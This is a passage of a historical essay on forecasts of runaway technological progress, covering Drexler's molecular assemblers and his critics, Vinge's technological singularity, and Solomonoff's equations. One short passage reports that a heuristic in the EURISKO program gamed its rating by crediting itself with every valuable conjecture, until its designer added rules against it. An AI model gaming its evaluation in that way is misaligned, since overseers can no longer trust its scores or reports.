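2. Genetic engineers can write DNA to order, so they can make bacteria produce whatever protein they specify.
3. Once they learn to design proteins that fold into chosen shapes, they can build machines from them, including arms that hold one molecule against another until the two bond.
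4. Protein machines fail when they dry out, freeze or overheat, so engineers will use them to build tougher machines from materials such as ceramic and diamond.
5. Some of these tougher machines will be assemblers. They will add a few atoms at a time to a workpiece, in almost any stable pattern. They will therefore be able to make almost anything that natural law allows, including more assemblers.

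The third step looked doubtful in 1986 because biochemists could not predict how a long protein chain would fold. Drexler replied that engineers did not need to, because they could choose chains that fold predictably. Natural proteins only have to fold correctly, so nothing makes them easy to predict. He pointed to short chains of a few dozen units that had folded as planned, and to an artificial protein that behaved like melittin, a toxin in bee venom. In a 1988 afterword to his earlier paper, Drexler noted that protein design had progressed substantially compared with prediction.

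For the later steps, Drexler relied on the cell as proof that molecular machines work. Although heat makes molecules vibrate, the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations, because enzymes check and correct the copy. He argued that existing molecular machines perform a range of basic functions, and that engineers can combine parts with these functions into complex machines. He concluded that "assemblers definitely are feasible".

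The cell shows only that soft machines in water can build biological molecules. An assembler would have to carry out a much wider range of reactions, often with hard materials. Drexler argued that evolution never produced one because a living thing cannot shut down while it replaces its ribosomes with something better. This answers the objection that evolution would already have produced assemblers if they were useful, but it does not show that one would work.

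Drexler expected these developments within ten to fifty years, but he put little weight on dates. He distinguished predictions of when a technology will arrive, which usually fail, from projections of what is physically possible, which rest on known laws. His example was Leonardo da Vinci, who understood geometry and leverage and so could draw workable ball bearings about three centuries before anyone used them. Leonardo's flying machines could never have worked, because nobody in his time understood aerodynamics. Drexler considered assemblers similar to the ball bearings, since physicists already knew the laws that govern ordinary matter.

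### Machines that copy themselves

A single assembler would be far too slow to make anything visible, so the proposal depends on assemblers that build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one made of a million atoms, with up to 10,000 moving parts. To copy itself it would also need extra arms, a tape of instructions, a device to read the tape, equipment to process chemicals and a simple mechanical computer of about 100 million atoms. He estimated the total at under 150 million atoms and assumed a billion to be safe. If the system places a million atoms a second, the time for one copy is

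1,000,000,000 atoms / 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1,000 seconds

or just under 17 minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions.

Drexler gave two reasons to accept that an assembler could place a million atoms a second. Some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. Small limbs also move faster than large ones. An insect's wing is about a thousand times shorter than a human arm and beats about a thousand times as often. An assembler's arm would be fifty million times shorter than a human one, so a million movements a second would be slow for it. The enzyme comparison is weaker, because a fast enzyme repeats one reaction, whereas an assembler would have to perform many different reactions in a set order.

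Because each copy also makes copies, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, so one machine becomes 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, which agrees with Drexler's "over 68 billion". If the original machine alone made copies, it would produce only 36 in that time. The growth in total mass can be calculated from the weight of one replicator, which would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms if it contained a billion carbon atoms.

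| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | about 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 65 | about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 740 kilograms |
| 38 hours | 138 | about 3 × 10⁴¹ | about that of the Earth |
| 43 hours | 156 | about 10⁴⁷ | about that of the Sun |

Drexler added that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before this. The calculation shows how quickly assemblers could multiply while raw materials, energy and space last.

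Even billions of assemblers could be slow to make large objects. Drexler considered a flat sheet covered with arms, each responsible for a patch 100 atoms wide. A patch holds 10,000 atoms per layer, so an arm placing a million atoms a second completes 100 layers a second. The sheet would take about an hour to add the thickness of paper and more than a year to add a metre. Faster arms would overheat. He proposed that small machines should make blocks for larger machines to stack, or that assemblers should first form a scaffold and then work throughout its volume. He described a rocket engine growing in a vat by the second method in less than a day.

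The same doubling made replicators dangerous. Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. People who followed nanotechnology called this the "gray goo problem". Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to emphasize that they could outcompete all living things and still be less interesting than a species of crabgrass. He was thinking of accidents, and concluded that some kinds involving replicating assemblers were too dangerous to risk. The computer scientist Bill Joy later made this fear much better known. Drexler wrote more about governments, which could use assemblers to build weapons quickly, watch everyone and dispense with their workers.

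### Automated engineering and the evidence of EURISKO

An assembler can build only what someone has designed, and human engineers would take a very long time to design something with billions of precisely placed parts. Drexler expected software to do much of this work. He distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. Research on technical AI leads towards automated engineering, while research on social AI leads towards a machine that can pass as a person in conversation, the test that Turing proposed in 1950. Drexler thought automated engineering would do more to speed up technology. He also thought it might be easier to achieve, because a machine that passes Turing's test must imitate human knowledge and ways of thinking as well as being intelligent.

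Some design work was already automated. A program called a silicon compiler could turn a description of what a circuit should do into a detailed chip layout with little or no human help. But such programs used only the knowledge that people had put into them, and did not learn from one design to the next.

Drexler found a better precedent in EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat and others at Stanford University. EURISKO worked with heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try and how to judge the result. It could also propose new heuristics and rate both old and new ones. One heuristic it generated reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable conjecture, and Lenat had to add further rules to remove heuristics that gained false credit in this way.

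In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to enter a national tournament of *Traveller TCS*, a naval war game set in the future, with about two hundred pages of rules for designing a fleet. He gave the program the rules, some starting heuristics and a battle simulator. It designed and tested fleets overnight, and in the morning he discarded the poor ones and guided the program. The other players laughed at his strange fleet, but it won every round. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. They told him they would cancel the competition if he won a third time, so he withdrew.

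The tournament shows that a program can find good designs that experienced people have missed, but it is weaker evidence for automated engineering in general. Lenat credited himself with about 60 per cent of the result and EURISKO with 40 per cent. The game's rules also fully described its world, so the simulator could test a fleet almost perfectly, whereas a simulated aircraft or molecule is only as good as the physics in the program. Lenat moved on in 1984 to Cyc, a long project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and EURISKO did not lead to the line of successors that Drexler expected.

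Drexler's molecular machines would suit automated design better than most products do. An engineer cannot calculate exactly when a forged metal part will crack, because that depends on tiny flaws in the metal. Assemblers would build parts with almost every atom in its intended place, so a simulation could match the real part much more closely.

### How each technology would hasten the other

Drexler expected companies and governments to start simulating molecules and designing machines that nobody could yet build as soon as assemblers were in prospect. He called this design-ahead. The work would have little visible effect for years. Then, soon after the first assembler appeared, engineers would turn a large stock of designs into hardware, so progress would look sudden to anyone who watched only finished products.

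Automated engineering strengthens this effect in two ways. Better design software helps chemists develop the molecular tools that lead to assemblers, so assemblers arrive earlier. It also adds to the stock of designs ready to build when they arrive, so the jump is bigger. Assemblers then improve the software's performance by building smaller and faster computers to run it. Drexler estimated that a mechanical computer with a billion bytes of storage could fit in a box about the size of a bacterium, and that electronic ones would be thousands of times faster than the microcomputers of the time. Faster computers would produce further designs, which the assemblers could build at once.

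Solomonoff's "speed explosion" did not include faster manufacturing, so manufacturing delays would limit it to ordinary exponential growth. Drexler expected those delays to shrink along with design time, because assemblers could build small experimental devices in minutes, without anyone having to order special parts or wait for delivery.

Drexler considered human-level AI harder to predict than assemblers. He wrote that assemblers needed only engineering based on known laws, while genuine artificial intelligence would require new insight into human psychology, and therefore new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". He still expected human-level AI to arrive, and he proposed a way to build it without understanding thought. Molecular machines would map the brain cell by cell, and engineers would then build artificial neurons and connect them in the same pattern. If every part worked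 correctly, so would the whole. In this plan assemblers come before human-level AI and make it possible, whereas Moravec expected ordinary progress in computing to be enough.

### A device a million times faster than a brain

Drexler used the copied brain to estimate how fast such a system could think. A synapse responds in thousandths of a second, and experimental electronic switches were already a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. He used the smaller ratio because the signals' travel time would limit the brain's speed. The electronic brain might fit in a cubic centimetre, which would shorten the signals' paths and raise its speed advantage to more than ten million times, but he kept his estimate at a million times to be cautious about heat.

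Drexler's example is a block of sapphire about the size of a coffee mug, full of circuits and cooling channels. It draws 15 megawatts, a million times the 15 watts or so that he allowed for a brain. Three tonnes of water a minute cool the block and leave it at boiling point. These figures are consistent, because 15 megawatts heats that flow of water by about 72 degrees Celsius.

The device does an engineer's year of work every ten seconds:

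10 seconds × 1,000,000 = 10,000,000 seconds ≈ 2,800 hours ≈ 350 working days of eight hours

The device does an engineer's year of work in ten seconds, or 360 years of work in an hour. In those ten seconds it uses about 42 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which Drexler priced at about a dollar, while the engineer's year would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. Drexler also considered running many fast minds at once. McCarthy had remarked that if engineers could put the equivalent of one mind in a metal skull, they could put ten thousand cooperating minds in a building. Drexler calculated that a large power station could run all of them at ten thousand times human speed. At 15 watts for a mind at normal speed, that comes to 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

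An AI system that designs quickly may still spend most of its time waiting for experiments. Drexler answered that engineers need many experiments because ordinary materials are unpredictable, while objects built to exact specifications would behave as calculated. Where experiments were still necessary, assemblers could build the apparatus in minutes and run a million tests at once. This answer works best for small machines that follow known physics. It works less well when the process under study is slow, because observing a drug's effects over ten years takes ten years, however many trials run at once.

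### A leap that ends on a plateau

Drexler's forecast begins with the long acceleration that Adams and Moravec described. He expected automated engineering and assemblers to turn it into "a great upward leap", in which many fields would reach the limits of natural law in a short time. Advance in those fields would then "halt on a lofty plateau of achievement".

He gave no equation, but adding a ceiling of 1,000 to the runaway equation dx/dt = 0.1x² produces this shape:

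dx/dt = 0.1x²(1 − x/1000)

Starting again from x = 1, the curve reaches 100 just before year ten instead of becoming infinite at year ten. It climbs from 100 to 990 in about two months, then slowly approaches 1,000 without passing it. At year nine it is at 9.8, compared with 10 without the ceiling, so past progress would give almost no clue to whether a ceiling lay ahead.

Drexler argued that hardware could improve only up to a ceiling. The arrangement of atoms in a piece of hardware determines what it can do, and quantum mechanics allows only a finite number of arrangements for a given collection of atoms. For any clearly defined goal, one arrangement must therefore be the best or tie for best, and once engineers reached it, progress towards that goal would stop permanently. He expected the strongest possible material to be roughly ten times as strong as the best steel wire of 1986, and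 no solid to survive at ordinary pressure much above 4,000 degrees Celsius.

Drexler also saw limits to growth in quantity. Settlers in space can spread no faster than light, so the volume they occupy grows at most with the cube of time, and an exponentially growing population would eventually outgrow it. He estimated that unchecked population growth would overrun the available resources within one or two thousand years. He saw no such limit to art or mathematics, where standards keep changing and include novelty.

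These limits set Drexler apart from writers who thought the singularity made the future unpredictable. He criticised the belief in limitless growth because it suggested that the future would be "utterly incomprehensible". He thought nobody could foresee the path, but physics fixed where it ended, so people could plan for it. He did allow one exception, which was close to Good's intelligence explosion. He wrote that AI systems that could build better AI systems would allow an explosion of capability with effects that were hard to anticipate.

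### Garfinkel and the chemists

The first objections to reach a wide readership came from chemistry. Simson Garfinkel (1990), a journalist with a degree in chemistry, reported the doubts of chemists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Critique of Nanotechnology*, a debate with Drexler in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. His main complaint was that Drexler treated atoms like the balls and sticks of a model. Robert Silbey, a professor of chemistry, told him that molecules vibrate and bend, and would not behave like the gears in Drexler's drawings. Drexler answered that all machines vibrate and bend. He agreed that heat matters much more at small scales, but he had calculated its effects on both assembler arms and mechanical computers.

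Garfinkel also asked how an arm could let go of an atom. Single atoms react strongly with whatever they touch, so an arm could easily pick one up but would need a lot of energy to release it. In his reply, Drexler conceded that his language had sometimes been misleading. He said assemblers would generally bring reactive molecules, rather than single atoms, together in the right position, and each reaction would add one or several atoms to the workpiece. He also withdrew his book's claim that a single chemical bond could serve as a bearing for gears. Such a bond is too weak and elastic, so he proposed sliding surfaces instead.

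Drexler and Garfinkel disagreed most about tools. In living things almost every molecular fragment needs its own protein to handle it, so Garfinkel doubted that one machine could build a wide variety of products. Drexler proposed specialised tools with a standard handle, and said that a limited set would be enough because a long series of simple operations can make a complex product. Garfinkel answered that this restated the question. He was right that Drexler had not identified a set of tools and shown that it would be enough. He was less fair when he asked how parts would get onto the assembler's conveyor belts, because Drexler had already explained that molecules would drift from the surrounding liquid into binding sites shaped to fit them, and that special-purpose machines would then load them onto the belts.

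Rick Danheiser, another chemist at the institute, said that parts of Drexler's design for a mechanical computer contained ring-shaped molecules that could not exist. Drexler replied that a similar ring, cyclobutadiene, is unstable mainly because its molecules react with one another when they meet. They would never meet inside a machine, he said, and chemists had already made the ring stable at room temperature by surrounding it with bulky side chains. Drexler said that Danheiser had agreed with this account of stability by telephone. Garfinkel remained unconvinced, and thought that the strain in four-sided rings made them a poor choice anyway.

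Garfinkel concluded from the argument over the ring that Drexler's whole proposal was hard to test. He reasoned that nobody can prove that something cannot exist, and that if a critic refuted one structure, Drexler could always draw another. Drexler considered this normal in engineering, where a project needs only one design that works. He compared his studies with those of the British Interplanetary Society, whose members argued in the 1930s that rockets could reach the Moon. The comparison only partly supports him, because rockets already flew in the 1930s and nobody in 1990 had built even a crude assembler.

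### Factories in place of free-standing replicators

Drexler answered demands for detail most fully in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on the physics of molecular machinery. He analysed desktop-sized factories, in which fixed molecular machines pass parts from one to the next, instead of the tiny self-replicating machines of his earlier design. He expected a 10-kilogram factory to turn simple chemicals into 10 kilograms of products in a few hours or less. In a letter that opens *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his first book, Drexler (2006) wrote that the self-replicating machines had turned out to be needlessly complex and inefficient.

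A fixed factory that depends on prepared chemicals cannot escape and consume the biosphere, so the change rules out the grey goo accident. It does much less to slow the leap, because capacity still doubles every ten hours if a factory can produce its own weight in that time and its products include the parts of another factory. At that rate, the 36 doublings that took the free-standing replicators ten hours would take 15 days. The danger from governments also remains, because it does not depend on machines that can survive in the wild.

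### The exchange with Richard Smalley

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped molecules of carbon, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He gave two reasons why a molecular robot could not build things atom by atom. To control a reaction, the robot would have to hold every atom near the place where the bond forms, and there is no room for that many "fingers" because they are made of atoms too. The atoms would also stick to the fingers. He called these the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers, and considered both fundamental.

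Drexler replied in two open letters in 2003, and *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between him and Smalley that December. Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them, because ribosomes and enzymes do precise chemistry without holding every atom separately. Smalley accepted this about enzymes but said that they work in water, and that a system that depends on them could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would bring reactive molecules together mechanically. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together seldom produces the desired reaction, because the surrounding atoms must also move in the right way. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories of runaway robots.

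Drexler gave himself too much credit when he claimed that Smalley had disproved only the nonsense in popular accounts and had made no convincing case against the technical proposal. Smalley's first argument did fail as a proof of impossibility, because ribosomes build complicated molecules without the fingers he described. His last objection was stronger. In 1999 Wilson Ho and Hyojune Lee had used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to bond a single carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom, so chemists can sometimes make a bond by positioning the molecules. But Drexler's factories would need many different reactions of this kind, with hardly any errors, and neither man could point to an experiment that settled whether this was possible.

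### The National Research Council's review

According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the United States Congress asked, as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme, for an independent opinion on whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices at the molecular scale. The council's committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and considered Drexler's kind of manufacturing separately from simpler processes in which molecules arrange themselves.

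The committee neither endorsed molecular manufacturing nor declared it impossible. It described the theoretical work as "visionary engineering analysis". It accepted that one can calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems in theory, but did not accept that anyone could predict them with confidence. The Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* reproduces a passage in which the committee said that the reliability of these systems was very difficult to predict and that no experiments appeared to support such predictions. The committee recommended experiments to test the theoretical models.

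Drexler welcomed the review as a milestone in a return to realism, and the Foresight Institute, which he had helped to found, stressed its call for experiments. Both descriptions are accurate but incomplete. In 1986 Drexler had called assemblers definitely feasible, while twenty years later the committee considered the performance of such systems an open question. Its verdict also weakens his contrast between assemblers and human-level AI, because he had put only AI beyond firm projection, and the committee was unwilling to make firm projections about molecular manufacturing either.

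### Molecular manufacturing in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 nobody had built an assembler or a molecular factory of the kind *Nanosystems* describes. The word "nanotechnology" had long since expanded to cover small particles, thin coatings and chip-making, and people now often call Drexler's proposal "atomically precise manufacturing". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that investigated the proposal's risks, chose this term partly because Drexler considered the evidence that atomically precise manufacturing is feasible stronger than the evidence for molecular nanotechnology.

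The early part of Drexler's route has gone well. In 2003 researchers designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, long before anyone could reliably predict how natural proteins fold, so he was right that design could come first. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Chemists have also made simple programmable molecular machines. In 2017 a group at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with an arm that could move a smaller molecule between two sites to produce any one of four products. But nobody has used protein machines to build tougher machines, the fourth step of his plan.

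Engineers who place single atoms instead use scanning tunnelling microscopes, large instruments that move a sharp tip across a surface. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor made by using such a microscope to position phosphorus atoms in silicon. The method is very precise, but it produces very few devices and the microscope cannot build a copy of itself, so it provides nothing like the doubling that Drexler's forecast depends on.

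Software now designs proteins, as Drexler expected, but molecular machines have not yet built faster computers in return. The software learns from large collections of data and makes little use of rules like EURISKO's. Manufacturers still make processors by projecting patterns of light onto silicon, a method Drexler classed as bulk technology in 1986. The longest period he allowed for the development of assemblers, fifty years, ends in 2036.

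## Vinge's argument that superhuman intelligence would end prediction

Drexler thought people could plan for a world of advanced technology, because the laws of physics set the limits of progress. Vernor Vinge drew the opposite conclusion from similar expectations. He argued that technology would soon produce minds more capable than human ones, that these minds would then decide what happened next, and that nobody living before them could foresee what they would do. He developed the argument in a magazine article in 1983, a novel in 1986 and a symposium paper in 1993.

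### A story that nobody could write

Vinge first met the problem as a science fiction writer. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), an essay on his fiction, his earliest story was about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence. His sister persuaded him to write about an enhanced chimpanzee instead, and the result, "Bookworm, Run!", appeared in 1966. When he later tried to sell the original story, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Authors can imagine a more intelligent chimpanzee because they are themselves more intelligent than chimpanzees, but they have no such experience to draw on for a superhuman character.

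In January 1983 Vinge turned this difficulty into a forecast, in an opinion piece of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. Human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that this already troubled science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he said, they needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

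In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, but the black hole gives the word a different emphasis. Light cannot escape from within a certain distance of a black hole's centre, so an outside observer cannot see past that boundary, which physicists call the event horizon. Vinge was mainly concerned with what people could see from outside, so "horizon" would have fitted his meaning better.

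Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) uses this idea in its plot. The characters have travelled into the future inside "bobbles", fields in which no time passes, and they come out after 2250 to find the Earth's cities empty. Vinge never shows the disappearance or confirms its cause, but he seems to favour the explanation that humanity became ultra-intelligent and left. Some characters remember the last years before the disappearance, in the early twenty-third century, when a group of slightly superhuman people were distilling antimatter from the Sun. Two years later, another group, slightly more intelligent, found such projects boring.

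The difficulty continued to shape Vinge's fiction. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that he believed in the singularity, so he had to invent reasons for it not to happen whenever he wanted to write about ordinary people in spaceships. But a novelist's difficulty is only weak evidence about the future, because writers have also failed to imagine many technical changes that involved no superhuman minds.

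### When Vinge first used the word

Later accounts disagree about where the word first appeared. Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) credits the 1986 novel with introducing the idea. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* credits the *Omni* article of January 1983, while *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates that article to January 1993. The 1983 date is correct, since Vinge lists the article under that year in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* and calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

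In a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes, Vinge said that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, shortly before the *Omni* piece. That date depends on his memory nearly twenty years later. The quoted passage from *Omni* has only "singularity", and the full phrase was in print by 1993, in the title of his symposium paper. Ulam had used "singularity" in print in 1958, but for the effects of technical progress in general.

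The word's meaning soon shifted back towards Ulam's. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, a character explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. Vinge considered this explanation incomplete. In the *Locus* interview, he said the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than humans.

### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented his full argument in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) claimed that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A slightly different version appeared in *Whole Earth Review* that winter.

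He described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
2. A large computer network and its users together become a superhuman entity.
3. People work so closely with computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
4. Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge said that having several routes gave him more confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But as he pointed out, the first three all need better computer hardware, so an end to progress in hardware would block all three.

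Vinge also used hardware trends to date the event. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and in 1993 he inferred that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability for this window.

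Vinge's dates are close to Moravec's. In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Vinge reported that most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could make the computers 10 billion times too slow. If hardware improved a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec assumed in *Mind Children*, the smaller gap would close in about 2012. The larger would close in about 2059, so Vinge's window depends on the second minority being wrong.

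Vinge's forecast also depends on programmers not falling too far behind the hardware. He expected them to make many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would appear only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only near the end of Moravec's range, superhuman machines would arrive after 2030.

Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would speed up progress. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change on living bodies. People can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as great as the one from animals to humans. These machines could also create still more intelligent ones, in less time than people had taken to create the first. Good had made this last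 point in 1965, and Vinge credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway".

Finally, he argued that competition would keep anyone from stopping. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so anyone who forbids it lets someone else have it first. Vinge thought this would hold even if every government understood and feared the danger. The argument is strongest for small steps that are each useful in themselves. It is weaker for the last step, because a government gains nothing by being the first to build a machine it expects to lose control of. Vinge's conclusion therefore depends on people not recognising the last step when they reach it. He expected this, since he thought the decisive event might surprise even the researchers who caused it.

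Vinge admired Drexler's account of how far technology could go and agreed that superhuman intelligence was near, but he did not think people could keep it safely confined.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a mind equivalent to a human's runs faster, from strong superhumanity, in which a mind also thinks in ways that no human can. To show the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

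Vinge's claim about prediction depends on strong superhumanity. A society of faster humans would make discoveries sooner, but its members would still want roughly what people want, and an outsider could guess at much of what they would do. Drexler's block of sapphire, which does a year of an engineer's work in ten seconds, is weak superhumanity. Vinge thought too many forecasts considered only the weak kind.

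Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity was hard to describe, but he expected such minds to exchange thoughts far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. Human ideas of good and evil assume separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly, so he thought these ideas would not fit the new era.

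Immortality would cause trouble too. After a few thousand years, a mind of fixed capacity would repeat itself like a tape loop. A mind that kept growing would avoid this, but it might eventually feel that it had little in common with the person it once was.

Vinge thought improving human minds, which he called intelligence amplification, might be much easier than building artificial ones, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a brain. Engineers could add to it without first understanding how it works. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and giving people access to computers wherever they were. He also discussed direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but surgeons would have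 to place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. He thought the Internet was advancing fastest of all the projects on his list.

Including this route makes his forecast harder to test. Vinge wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the highest score on any written intelligence test. If a person with a tool counts as a superhuman intelligence, the event has no clear date and may have happened before the period he predicted. The forecast is definite only if it refers to a machine, or a closely linked group, that outperforms people with ordinary computers.

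Vinge also described what people would notice as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would become commonplace more quickly. The final change would be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and he spoke of a new era within a month or two, or even a day or two.

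### What Vinge expected if no singularity came

Vinge acknowledged that he might be wrong, citing Penrose's and Searle's arguments against thinking machines and the possibility that neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed. If any of these objections was correct, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Nothing would ever "wake up", although computers would be very powerful and excellent at processing signals.

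Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be an end of progress. He compared it to the future that the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969, and noted that Stent had said superhuman intelligence would upset his prediction.

Vinge later became more explicit about his uncertainty. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) he said that the singularity was "not at all a sure thing" but was the most likely scenario without a catastrophe, and added that it could itself be catastrophic. In 2007 he gave a talk on futures without it. The Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* summarises three scenarios, which Vinge compared on a graph of human population and power sources extending 50,000 years into the past and future. In the bleakest, environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation, and a war leaves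 a few survivors whose descendants die out.

### Solomonoff's equations for the runaway

Vinge gave no equations for the runaway, but the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had published some eight years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to the price of computing once machines joined the people who were working to reduce it. He used four quantities:

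- c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as many artificial researchers as there are human ones.
- A is a constant that links the size of the community to its rate of progress.

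The community grows by the amount of computing power that the money buys:

dc/dt = Rx

The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community:

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone halve the price every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The squared term produces the same kind of growth as the equation dx/dt = 0.1x², and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff calculated how long this takes at three rates of spending. Solving his equation exactly gives slightly shorter times than his.

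| R | Years to infinity, as printed | Years to infinity, solved exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.0 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.4 |

Cutting the spending by 99% makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

To date the infinity point, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall about a thousandfold by 2025, to $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 and puts the infinity point in about 2036. Growth looks modest for most of that time. The community doubles after 5.3 years, reaches ten times its original size after 9.8, and reaches a hundred times only about six weeks before the infinity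 point.

The date also assumes that somebody has written a program with human problem-solving ability. Solomonoff thought this required a general theory of problem solving. He expected the theory to take one to fifty years, and thought two to twenty-five much more likely. Machines that could improve themselves or read English might follow five to ten years after the theory, and human ability in some fields a few years later. If the theory took fifty years, the infinity point would move to about 2070.

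He did not believe in the infinity itself, writing that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling. Each earlier fall had needed a radically new technology, such as the transistor or the integrated circuit, and he admitted that he was taking the undiscovered ones on faith. He still thought the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the eleven years, which would fit a century of inventions, from relativity to the digital computer, into a single year.

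In an afterthought, he said his estimate of the hardware's cost might be three to ten times too low. If the cost halves every four years, a tenfold error adds about thirteen years. But he also thought he had overestimated the number of machines needed by at least as much, because scientists share ideas slowly, through words, while the parts of one large machine could share everything.

Later writers usually describe a simpler speed explosion, in which the researchers think faster and faster. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it "Solomonoff's law" and quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. In Solomonoff's own model, progress speeds up because the number of researchers grows instead.

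### Whether better minds would produce runaway progress

In 1998 Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's argument from about a dozen scientists, philosophers and writers. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, remarked that a simple "resistive term" can remove the singularity from any equation, and that something in the world always supplies one. Solomonoff's model shows what such a term has to do. He assumed that each further improvement in computing is as easy as the last. If improvements instead become harder in proportion to the progress already made, the second equation changes to

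d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x

Growth is then only exponential. With R = 0.1, the community doubles about every 5.3 years and never becomes infinite. If the difficulty increases more slowly than this, for instance as the square root of x, the community still becomes infinite, but later. The runaway therefore depends on how fast the problems get harder as researchers solve them.

Hanson gave reasons to think improvements get harder quickly. People make the easiest ones first. Students become better at learning as they learn, but teachers begin with the most valuable ideas, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Average scores on intelligence tests rose steadily for a century without accelerating. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the chips they had to design became more complicated. Hanson concluded that an increase in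 intelligence would cause a single jump in economic output but no lasting rise in its growth rate.

Moore's law counts directly against Solomonoff's second equation, in which a more capable community should halve the price of computing in less time. It is less decisive against Vinge's argument, because engineers used computers but were not replaced by them. The engineers still had to think at human speed, and their numbers could grow no faster than universities could train them. The limit on numbers would not apply to Solomonoff's machines, since he assumed that anyone could copy a trained machine cheaply.

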